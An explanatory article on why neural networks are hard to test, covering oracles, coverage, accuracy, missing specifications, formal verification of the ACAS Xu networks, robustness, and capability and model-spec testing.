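# Why neural networks are hard to test: specification, data and opacity

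## What does testing a neural network involve?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Over half a century, engineers have developed methods for choosing the inputs, judging the results and deciding when to stop. These methods are poorly suited to neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, because a training procedure derives a network's rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. Researchers usually give three reasons for the difficulty: nobody has written down what the network should do, its behaviour comes from training data, and nobody can read its internals.

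### A test and its oracle

A test has three parts: an input, the program's output, and a way to decide whether that output is right. The third part is called the test oracle, a term that first appeared in a 1978 paper by William Howden, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues. An oracle can be a label attached to the input beforehand, a written rule, a second program that does the same job, or a person who judges the output. Barr and colleagues observe that most industrial testing has no formal specification to check against, so the tester acts as the oracle and inspects the outputs by hand. Many oracles are partial, meaning they give a verdict for only some inputs. Oracles can also accept wrong outputs or reject right ones, and in general no practical oracle avoids both errors.

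A wrong output is a failure, and the defect that causes it is a fault. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's handbook of software engineering, distinguishes the two because testing reveals failures, but engineers can only remove faults. A failure cannot always be traced to a unique fault, since several different changes to a program may each make the failure go away.

### Knowing when to stop

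Even for a simple program, running every possible test could take months or years. Testers therefore need an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough. A program's specification is the statement of required behaviour that determines whether a given output is acceptable. For example, the specification for a program that sets bus fares by age could be a notice at the stop stating that children aged twelve or under travel free and everybody else pays 5.

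```
fare = 5
if age < 12:
    fare = 0
print(fare)
```

The simplest criterion is statement coverage, which requires the tests to run every line at least once. A single test with age 8 does that. Branch coverage requires the tests to make every decision in the program go both ways, so it needs a second test, such as age 40, that skips the third line. Branch coverage is the stronger criterion because any set of tests that covers all branches also covers all statements (Pezzè and Young, 2007). Both are forms of code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have exercised.

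The two tests both run the second line and pass, and branch coverage is 100%. But the program charges a twelve-year-old the full fare, because that line has "<" where the notice requires "<=".

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines an adequacy criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test set t. Its value is either true or false, which serves as a stopping rule, or a number between 0 and 1, which measures how thorough the tests are. The criterion does not measure whether the outputs were right; the oracle determines that separately. In the 1970s, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart wanted a criterion that would guarantee that a program contained no errors if it passed an adequate set of tests, but researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets their requirements. The criteria in use are approximations, and Zhu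 and colleagues conceded that the exact relationship between satisfying a criterion and being correct was unclear.

Branch coverage belongs to white-box testing, which uses the internals of the system under test. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs, and it does better on the bus fare example. A common black-box technique, boundary value analysis, places tests at the edges of the ranges in the specification, where faults are thought to be more common. A tester applying it to the notice would try eleven, twelve and thirteen, and the test at twelve would fail.

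Another black-box approach is to draw test inputs at random from the operational distribution, meaning the inputs a system receives in use, weighted by how often each occurs. This approach is worse at finding faults that affect only rare inputs. If one passenger in a hundred is twelve years old, a hundred random tests have a 37% chance of including no twelve-year-olds and so missing the fault.

### What a neural network is

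One example is a pedestrian detector in a car that receives one camera image at a time and outputs yes or no. *Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020), a review of 70 studies, gives a similar example of a car in which a pedestrian-protection network and a lane-keeping network pass their outputs to a decision-making component, which sets the steering, throttle and brake.

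The detector is a neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons in the first layer take the image's pixels as input, and neurons in later layers take the activations of the previous layer. The last layer produces the number that the car's software treats as a yes or a no.

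Training determines a network's weights. People label a large collection of images as containing a pedestrian or not, and the training program runs the images through the network. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and an optimiser repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Developers keep two groups of labelled images out of this process. They use the validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and the held-out test set to estimate the finished network's accuracy. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, by Ben Braiek and Khomh, describes the change from ordinary programming as one from deduction to induction, because programmers write rules as code, whereas training infers rules from examples.

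Code coverage is not a useful measure for testing neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly a short sequence of calls to library functions, and, as Riccio and colleagues note, a single input executes all of it, so any set of tests scores 100%. Researchers have looked for substitutes inside the network, beginning in 2017 with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

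### Accuracy is an average

The word "testing" already had a meaning in machine learning before software engineers took up the subject. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) distinguish the two usages in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*. Machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate its accuracy, while software testers examine a system's behaviour more broadly and look for faults. Researchers use a held-out test set to estimate accuracy. A software tester would call this a black-box test, with the labels as the oracle and a random sample as the inputs.

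Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, give the definition. Let D be the distribution of future inputs, h(x) the network's output for an input x, and c(x) the true label. Correctness is then a probability:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

Nobody has the future inputs, so developers estimate E(h) by the share of the m test images on which the output matches the label:

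Ê(h) = (number of matches) / m

Suppose the detector is right on 9,900 of 10,000 test images. The 100 failures might be blurred and half-hidden figures with little in common, or they might be the only images that show someone in a wheelchair. Accuracy is 99% in both cases, but in the second the detector fails on every test image of a wheelchair user, and a tester would want to assess that case separately.

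The average also depends on how common each kind of image is. Outside a hospital, where wheelchair users might appear in one image out of twenty, the same detector would be wrong five times as often as on the test set. Accuracy on the held-out set is a good estimate of accuracy in use only to the extent that the set resembles the operational distribution, and Zhang and colleagues say that test data usually does not fully represent future data.

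Ordinary software testing is stricter, treating any departure from the expected output as a defect that should be fixed. Felderer and Ramler (2021), in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, remark that a system with 99% accuracy fails in about one run out of a hundred, and that everyone accepts this in advance. At ten images a second, such a system would give a wrong answer every ten seconds on average.

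When the detector is considered alone, a wrong yes or no is a failure. It doesn't necessarily make the car fail, because the decision-making component can allow for uncertainty or slow down when in doubt. The car can also fail after a correct detection. Ben Braiek and Khomh open with the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018. According to the news report they cite, the car detected her but did not swerve.

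### Where the fault can sit

The fault in the bus program is one missing character, but it is less clear where the fault lies in a detector that misses people in wheelchairs. Zhang and colleagues define a machine-learning bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones, and they name three places where a bug can occur.

- **The data.** The training images may include hardly any wheelchair users, or the people who labelled them may have marked such images "no pedestrian".
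- **The learning program**, the code that developers write to build and train the network. It might shrink every image so far that seated figures dissolve into the background.
- **The framework**, the library that supplies the underlying algorithms, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. An error there can affect any network whose developers rely on the faulty routine.

The weights are not among the three, although they produce the wrong answer. To repair the detector, developers normally change something upstream and train again. Because training involves chance, even retraining on the same data may produce a network that behaves differently, so tests that the old network passed have to be rerun. The fault is also hard to locate, because low accuracy typically results from several components together. And the definition depends on "required" conditions, which nobody has stated in full for the detector.

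### Three causes and their predictions

Felderer and Ramler include all three usual causes in a list of eight challenges, but the survey *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (2021) found that the key testing issues in the literature it reviewed mostly concerned data. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026) still counted the missing oracle, the size of the problem domain and the lack of a reliable rule for ending a test among the major limits of traditional methods. These lists don't show how much each cause contributes. To find out, one has to ask what would change if that cause were removed.

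The detector may be hard to test mainly because nobody has specified, for every image, whether yes or no is acceptable. The definition may not settle whether to count a person on a billboard, a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a reflection in a shop window. Until it does, a tester cannot call the output for such an image a failure. If this is the main cause, completing the specification should make the detector about as easy to test as the bus fare. Testers could recognise failures and use the edges of the definition to decide where to look for them. If the detector remained hard to test, the main cause would have to lie elsewhere.

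One explanation for the difficulty is the data. Training images shape the detector's behaviour and test images determine what the accuracy figure measures, but both are only samples of what happens on the road. Under this explanation, testing is hard because of gaps between the samples and the operational distribution. More images, correct labels and the right proportions of night, rain and wheelchairs should close those gaps. A detector that scored well on a faithful sample but still had failures its testers needed to know about and missed would be evidence against this explanation.

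Opacity means that people, including a network's developers, cannot say what rule it follows to reach its outputs, even when they can see every weight. The second line of the bus program treats ages thirteen and forty alike, so a tester who reads it knows that one test can stand for every age in between. The detector's weights give a human reader no comparable basis for inferring from its result on one wheelchair image how it will handle the next. If opacity is why networks are hard to test, a method for reading their internals should let testers use fewer, better-aimed tests and find faults that black-box testers miss.

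Felderer and Ramler ask why opacity should make networks hard to test when engineers routinely test ordinary software as a black box. They answer that conventional software comes with specifications and requirements, which give testers the knowledge they cannot get from a network. If they are right, opacity is a problem mainly where a specification is missing, and a tester who had one could largely do without reading the weights.

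## Is the obstacle that nobody can say what the right output is?

The difficulty of judging outputs is older than machine learning. Testers call it the oracle problem, where an oracle is a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, questioned the common assumption that testers have an oracle. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the correct output would take the tester an extraordinary amount of time. Some of these programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows yet, such as how a new bridge will sway in the wind.

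There are partial ways around this obstacle. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 and found 76 about implicit oracles, which detect obvious faults such as crashes. Testers can use an implicit oracle without knowing anything about the program's task. But it is of little use for a neural network, which normally returns an output whether or not that output makes sense. For example, a pedestrian detector that misses somebody outputs "no" instead of crashing.

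The detector only partly fits Weyuker's definition. Anybody can look at a typical street image and see whether it contains a pedestrian, so an oracle exists for that image. But people cannot write down the rule they are using, and they are slow. At ten images a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 images, which would take a person twenty hours to check at two seconds each.

### From one doubtful output to a system nobody can debug

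Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that a missing specification causes problems far beyond judging single outputs. They compare a program that calculates income tax with a system that writes captions for photographs.

They argue that developers use machine learning when they can't write a rule for the right output. Programmers of tax software can find their rules in tax law, but the developers of the captioning system had only photographs with captions that people had written, so they trained a network to imitate those captions. If this is right, better-organised developers could not have avoided the problem, because a team that could write a complete rule for captions could program it directly. The argument doesn't hold for every network, since engineers sometimes train one to imitate an existing program that is too slow, and the slow program can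 then serve as the oracle.

Without a specification, developers also judge a learned model by how well it fits its purpose, usually by its accuracy, and expect some outputs to be wrong. Kästner and colleagues remark that 30% accuracy would be good for some hard problems, while 99% is merely acceptable for others. One wrong tax return proves that a tax program has a fault, but one bad caption may be among a captioning model's expected errors, so the tester has to collect many more bad captions before concluding that the error rate is too high.

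The last step is to find which part is at fault. The tax program in the example has three parts, which calculate income, calculate deductions and write the return. When a return is wrong, the tester checks whether each part's output meets its specification for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income part.

Accuracy figures do not allow this kind of reasoning. Suppose three learned parts are each right on 95% of their test inputs, and those inputs correspond. All three could be right on as few as 85% of the inputs, if their errors never coincide, or as many as 95%, if they always do. The figures also don't show whether a later part would make up for an earlier part's mistake.

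The captioning system comes from Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. It also has three parts, each trained separately:

- The visual detector takes the photograph and lists words that may apply to it, each with a score.
- The language model turns those words into 500 likely sentences without receiving the photograph.
- The reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

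One caption described a blender on top of a cake, but the photograph contained no blender. The visual detector listed "blender" with a fairly low score of 0.57, the language model produced an implausible sentence from it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. All three parts contributed to the error, and there was no specification for deciding which one was at fault.

Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The visual detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on one. When Nushi and colleagues corrected the detector's list, the caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. They explain that the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it produced a sentence about a person instead.

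Correcting one part can spoil the output of a tax program too. If the income and deductions parts each wrongly add 1,000, the errors cancel, and correcting only the income part makes the tax wrong. But the tester can check the deductions part against its specification, find the fault, and correct it. The language model was much less clearly at fault for adding a person. Kästner and colleagues point out that it is acceptable for this part to make up objects if that leads to more plausible captions, and that the model usually worked despite mistakes in the word list.

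The teddy bear case is real but not typical. Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to rate the captions of 1,000 images, and counted a caption as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it at least four out of five. The workers also corrected the output of each part of the captioning system by hand, to simulate an improved version of that part.

| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
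|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Visual detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the visual detector's whole output helped on average, while correcting only the activities made almost no difference. The experiment also qualifies the claim about blame. The system's designers had assumed that the visual detector most needed improvement, but Nushi and colleagues' results suggested it was the reranker, and they found this without a specification for any part. Their method ranks the parts by how much a correction would help, but it does not establish which part behaved incorrectly. It also needs intermediate outputs that people can read and correct. Some entries in the same captioning competition instead used a single model, now a common design, which produces no word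 list for a worker to correct.

### Four ways to lack a specification

The phrase "no specification" covers several situations, and a tester can repair only some of them.

Sometimes the requirement is merely unwritten. The pedestrian detector's developers may never have discussed pictures of people on billboards, but they could decide in one meeting that the detector should ignore them. A tester can fill this gap by asking the developers and recording their answer.

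Other requirements are impossible to write as a usable rule. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example "Return only images that contain stop signs". The sentence is clear, but nobody can turn it into a rule that picks out exactly the images with stop signs. Berry has the same doubt about a proposed requirement that a detector recognise pedestrians on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs. Such a list of capabilities is a partial specification, but a tester cannot use it to determine which images show a person in a wheelchair.

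The tester cannot write a rule that gives the right output for every image, but people agree about most images, so the tester can pay them for labels. Each label covers only one image. Testers can also find some failures without labels by checking a metamorphic relation, which is an expected relationship between the outputs for two related inputs.

With captions, people may disagree even about a single output. One judge might prefer a short, accurate caption and another a more detailed one with a small mistake. Nushi and colleagues deliberately did not tell their workers which quality mattered more for the overall rating, and settled differences by majority vote, which hides how divided the judges were. Barr and colleagues define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. A tester could use one to record that division, but someone with authority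 over the product has to settle the dispute by deciding what the product should do.

Finally, a specification may exist only as a tolerated error rate. Berry thinks that specifications for these systems should take roughly this form, with measures, acceptable values for them, and enough about the context to justify those values. In one of his examples, a program searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, of which 190 really contain one. Two common measures are recall, the share of the stop-sign images that the program found, and precision, the share of the returned images that contain a stop sign:

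recall = 190/200 = 95%

precision = 190/400 = 47.5%

These values could be good enough for a program that collects training images, because people can go through the 400 and discard the wrong ones. In a self-driving car, the same precision would mean many unnecessary stops, and other drivers might rear-end it. Berry suggests requiring the program to do at least as well as people. He guesses that people reach about 99% on both measures, but he has not measured this.

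A tester can check a network's error rate, and can ask for separate rates under different conditions. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) sketches a specification that divides driving into four conditions, from fine days (40% of the test data) to rainy nights (10%), and sets separate targets for each. The network should recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night. But however detailed the targets are, they cannot be used to judge the output for a single image, because a pedestrian the network misses at night might be one of the permitted 15%.

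### Attempts to count the effects

Kuwajima and colleagues also tried to work out which characteristics of learned models disrupt ordinary quality assurance most. They started from SQuaRE, an international standard that defines measures of software quality as formulas. Functional correctness, for example, is

X = 1 − A/B

where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. The standard calls quantities such as A and B "quality measure elements". The three researchers went through 366 of them and asked whether each would become hard to measure because of any of four characteristics of learned models:

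- **Lack of a requirements specification**, which affected 8 elements.
- **Lack of robustness**, meaning that a slight change in the input can change the output drastically. It affected 7.
- **Lack of transparency**, which affected 3.
- **Lack of a design specification**, which affected 2.

That makes 20 problems among 1,464 combinations. One concerns emergency braking. Pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, so it isn't clear whether detecting pedestrians is one function or many. The correctness formula therefore has no definite value.

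The small total does not mean that ordinary methods are 98.6% suitable for neural networks, because each element counts once no matter how much depends on it. The number of incorrect functions, for example, matters more to a tester than most of the other elements. The researchers also relied on their own judgement, used automated driving as their example, and did not measure how much effort any of these problems causes. Their analysis can show where the terms of a conventional standard do not fit neural networks, but not how hard testing is.

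The ranking also depends on the categories. Data is not among the four characteristics, but three of the eight requirements problems concern the environments or contexts in which people would use the product. Four of the seven robustness problems concern rare cases that testers are likely to miss. If these seven counted as data problems, data would come first with seven and the missing requirements specification second with five. The analysis gives some support to the view that specification is a bigger obstacle than opacity, but it cannot separate specification from data.

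People who build these systems often complain about specifications. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) draws on 50 papers from 2010 to 2022 in which researchers interviewed or surveyed practitioners. The papers reported 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, though seven papers gave no number and some people may have taken part in more than one study. Nahar and colleagues extracted 520 passages about challenges and sorted them into groups.

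In 19 of the 50 papers, practitioners described difficulties with testing and debugging that Nahar and colleagues grouped under "lack of specifications". In 17, practitioners described vague problem definitions, which made it hard to translate a business goal into a measure of the model's performance. Data quality was also a challenge in 17 papers.

The group of 19 papers mixes several complaints. Nahar and colleagues cite ten papers for the difficulty of defining how many mistakes, and what kinds, are acceptable. This problem of the tolerated error rate fits their heading well. They cite five for the difficulty of choosing good test data that represent real use, which is at least as much a data problem. They mention low interpretability elsewhere, as one reason practitioners found that testing models one at a time was not enough. The headings are the researchers' summaries, and Kästner,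 who co-wrote the paper, had made the argument about missing specifications two years earlier.

Nahar and colleagues warn that their numbers are counts of papers rather than people, and that practitioners may have faced challenges that a paper doesn't mention, since many of the studies were about something else. Their summary is good evidence that practitioners in many companies have trouble deciding what a model should achieve. It cannot show whether testing would become easy once they had decided, and it covers a period before most companies began building products on large language models.

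### Ordinary software has weak specifications too

Most conventional programs don't have complete specifications either, an objection Kästner and colleagues raise themselves. They note that most specifications in practice are informal texts, such as a library's documentation, and that many cover only part of the behaviour or are not written down. Testers' oracles are fallible too, and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes them as heuristics. If testers of ordinary software manage under these conditions, the lack of a specification cannot by itself explain why neural networks are so much harder to test.

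Blame can be unclear in ordinary software as well. Kästner and colleagues describe two plugins for the blogging program WordPress. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with weather information, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a smiley. Neither developer broke a specification, because neither had to consider the other plugin.

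Kästner and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that machine learning worsens an old problem rather than creating a new one. Developers of learned models usually know the model's goal and can sometimes state firm requirements, for instance about fairness, so they have at least a partial specification. Developers of conventional software have long dealt with incomplete specifications by testing the whole system as well as its parts and by building in safe defaults. For example, when several components of a car suggest different speeds, the car can always take the lowest.

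They do, however, point to one advantage of ordinary software. Most gaps in its specifications are rules that nobody has written down, and its developers can in principle supply them on demand. If a programmer asks whether dogs travel free, the bus company can answer in a sentence, and the programmer can turn the answer into a line of code. The developers of the pedestrian detector can also say in a sentence that people on billboards don't count, but nobody can turn that into a rule for telling a billboard from a person. A neural network's task often includes requirements like this one, which nobody can write as a rule.

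Some conventional programs also lack an oracle, including calculations that Weyuker classes as non-testable. The tester of the bridge program doesn't know how far the bridge will sway, but can still compare the code line by line with the equations it is supposed to solve. A tester can't check the pedestrian detector's weights this way, both because the weights are opaque and because there is no specification to compare them with.

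## Does testing become easier once a specification is written down?

If a missing specification were the main obstacle, a neural network with precise written requirements should be about as easy to test as the bus fare program. Few networks come close to having such requirements. One exception is a family of networks for keeping aircraft apart. Researchers wrote rules for these networks that were exact enough for a computer to check.

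### Ten rules for avoiding a collision

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 small neural networks that reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these networks obey certain rules.

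Each network receives the distance ρ and angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both. It outputs five scores: one for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and one each for a weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

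Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. The third states that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Formally, for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

at least one turn must have a lower score y than "clear of conflict":

min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) < y_clear

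Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so a ψ of 3.10 means the headings are almost opposite. At these speeds the aircraft would reach each other in less than a second.

With this property, a tester can automatically judge the output for any input in the region, without labels. Choosing which inputs to test is still hard. Earlier certification work had run the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in the networks. If a fault affected one encounter in ten million, 1.5 million random encounters would have an 86% chance of missing it. A tester also can't tell from the weights which other inputs a single test represents, as they could from the code of the bus program.

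### Searching a whole region at once

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that meets a property's conditions but produces a forbidden output. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every input that meets those conditions.

The neurons in these networks use the function max(0, z), so each one outputs either zero or the sum it has computed. If we knew which case applied to each neuron, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard technique, could search for a counterexample. But each network has 300 neurons, which allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore lets a neuron's output temporarily violate this function, then repairs it, and considers the two cases separately only after repairing the same neuron five times. It also narrows the range of values each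 neuron can take, which often rules out one of the cases.

| Rule | Networks | Outcome | Time for finished searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proven, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2. For the same intruder, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proven, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. For an intruder ahead and approaching, never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proven | 8 hours |
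| 7. With a large vertical separation, never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | none |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |

Across all ten properties, Katz and colleagues obtained 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and five searches did not finish. The finished searches took about ten days of computing. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

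The counterexample to rule 8 exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table on that input, and simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. The researchers expected retraining to fix it.

The 35 counterexamples to rule 2 arose instead because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the rule rather than the networks. A formal specification made the violations easy to recognise, but people still had to decide whether each one mattered. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) propose using failures as a reason to explore alternative requirements. They write that developers still lack a systematic process for working out what learned systems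 should do.

### Verification since 2017

Programs like Reluplex, called verifiers, have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the latest round of an annual contest between verifiers. That round included 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers solved all of them, proving 139 and refuting 47. The contest still uses rule 2, so most of those 47 refutations probably concern behaviour that Katz and colleagues described as acceptable.

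Verifiers can also handle much larger networks if the region of inputs is small enough. The best verifier solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It solved only 38 of 60 problems about six smaller image classifiers, but the organisers had deliberately included many hard cases in that set. When they ran the same verifier on 60,000 properties of these smaller classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, it left only 5% undecided.

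Verifiers are programs too, and they contain faults. Eight of the thirteen in the contest gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed verifier gave 94. The organisers usually don't know the true answer in advance, so they also have an oracle problem. For one set of 100 problems, the proposer avoided it by building networks out of logical formulas whose answers he already knew.

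Even a formal rule leaves room for interpretation, because computers round numbers. A counterexample very close to the limit may break a rule on one computer and satisfy it on another. Earlier contests allowed counterexamples to miss the stated conditions slightly, so two verifiers could in principle give opposite answers to the same problem and both be counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly. Its output could still miss by up to 0.0001 and earn full points, but Ladner and colleagues did not penalise a verifier whose claimed proof was contradicted only by such a counterexample.

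### Robust is not the same as right

Nobody can write the rule "say yes if the image shows a pedestrian" as inequalities on pixels. Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore often check a weaker property that they can write down. Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to an input x. The network is locally robust at x, for a chosen distance δ, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

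The expression on the right means that no input number differs by more than δ between x and x′. For an image, this limits how much each pixel may change. An adversarial example within that distance is a counterexample.

Katz and colleagues checked the robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At the first, Reluplex found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 but proved robustness for δ = 0.025. They expected that people would have to set an acceptable δ for each point individually.

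The formula compares two outputs of the same network and does not include the correct label. A pedestrian detector that outputs "no" for every image is therefore locally robust everywhere, for any δ. If a detector misses a wheelchair user and is robust at that image, it also misses the same person in every slightly altered copy. Robustness can be undesirable if δ is large enough that the region includes images that should have a different label.

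Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and on which a verifier proves it robust. One of the six classifiers in the difficult contest set had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% on small photographs in ten categories, but its certified accuracy was 66.0% when every colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Measuring certified accuracy requires correct labels, so the formal property does not remove the need for an oracle.

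The proven regions can also be very small compared with the changes a camera encounters. One set of contest problems concerns recognizing objects in a room when the camera shifts by on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. The best verifiers solved 99 of the 100 problems, but a robot's camera would leave such a region almost immediately.

Some researchers describe larger changes by adding a second network that generates images. In another contest problem, a generator produces a camera image from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network being tested estimates the distance from that image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate is close enough to the distance requested. The rule is then about five understandable numbers instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images that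 the generator can produce, and the generator is a learned network that would also need testing.

### Rules that catch some wrong outputs

Other written rules apply only to a model's output. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 22 videos of road traffic and six models that draw boxes around objects and choose labels for them from a list of 41. Researchers wrote 243 logical rules about which labels can occur together. For example, a traffic light cannot be both red and green, and it cannot move.

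The models' developers normally choose a confidence level above which a label counts as part of the output. At every level the researchers tried, at least 89% of the predictions broke one or more rules. A program can find all these violations without anybody labelling the videos, so in this respect writing down a specification made testing much easier.

But a prediction that satisfies all 243 rules may still be wrong. If a model labels a red light green and adds no contradictory label, the mistake breaks none of the rules.

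Giunchiglia and colleagues also trained models to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one to ten years. A person's ten-year risk cannot be lower than their five-year risk, because everybody who develops the disease within five years also does so within ten. If rₙ is the predicted risk within n years, the rule is

rₙ ≥ rₘ whenever n > m

Neural networks broke this rule for more than 99% of the patients, and simpler models called random forests did so for about 20%. A separate model made the predictions for each number of years, so nothing in the design enforced the rule. A tester might have to wait ten years to check a prediction against the facts, but can check the rule immediately. Testers still have to measure both accuracy and violations, because the random forests had the fewest violations but also the lowest predictive performance at five years.

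Developers can sometimes build such a rule into a model, for example by designing it so that predicted risk cannot fall over time. This makes tests for that rule largely unnecessary, but developers still need to test whatever the rule doesn't cover.

### Turning an expectation into test data

Many expectations of a model's behaviour are easy to state in words but impossible to write as formulas. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) suggest treating each one as a "capability", a fine-grained specification of the expected behaviour. Testers turn the capability into a set of examples and measure how often the model fails on them.

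One of their examples is that a pedestrian detector should recognise people in wheelchairs. Suppose testers collect 400 new images of wheelchair users, in which the right answer is always yes, and the detector answers "no" to 60 of them. Its failure rate for this capability is

60/400 = 15%

If the same detector is wrong on only 1% of the ordinary test set, an error rate of 15% is a clear weakness, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Yang and colleagues regard a capability as a soft specification, because one failure does not prove that the model lacks it.

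The testers also need enough images. If they had found only 20 and the detector had missed three, the failure rate would again be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. And if nearly all the images show people on pavements in daylight, the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would spot someone crossing a road at night.

Testers can collect new images for such tests or reuse existing ones. To check performance in bad weather, they can alter sunny images to look rainy, which is cheaper but requires the artificial rain to resemble real rain. To compare age groups, they can divide an existing test set by the pedestrians' ages if it includes enough people in each group.

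Yang and colleagues ran a small experiment to see whether capability tests provide information that accuracy doesn't. They trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether reviews of home and kitchen products were positive. The versions had similar accuracy on those reviews but differed on ten other kinds, such as film reviews. The researchers then tested eight capabilities, including handling negation, by selecting reviews that contained particular words. The capability results significantly improved predictions of the models' accuracy on five of the ten other kinds of review. Results on randomly chosen subsets did not improve the predictions to a similar degree.

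This is modest evidence that the checklist helps, since it comes from one task and a model that is now old. It also shows that a test may only loosely measure the capability it is meant to check. The negation test used reviews containing "not" or "n't", which made up 51.6% of the total, so it was almost a repeat of the ordinary test. A review can contain "not" without the word affecting its verdict, so a model can pass such a test without understanding negation.

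### Specifications for language models

Large language models answer such varied requests that no list of capabilities could cover them all. Some developers publish long documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how the models should behave. Developers also use these documents in training, so an unclear sentence can affect both what the model learns and how testers judge it.

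Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations that written specifications do not settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address the company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. The final collection contained more than 410,000 requests, from which the researchers selected 300,000 varied ones.

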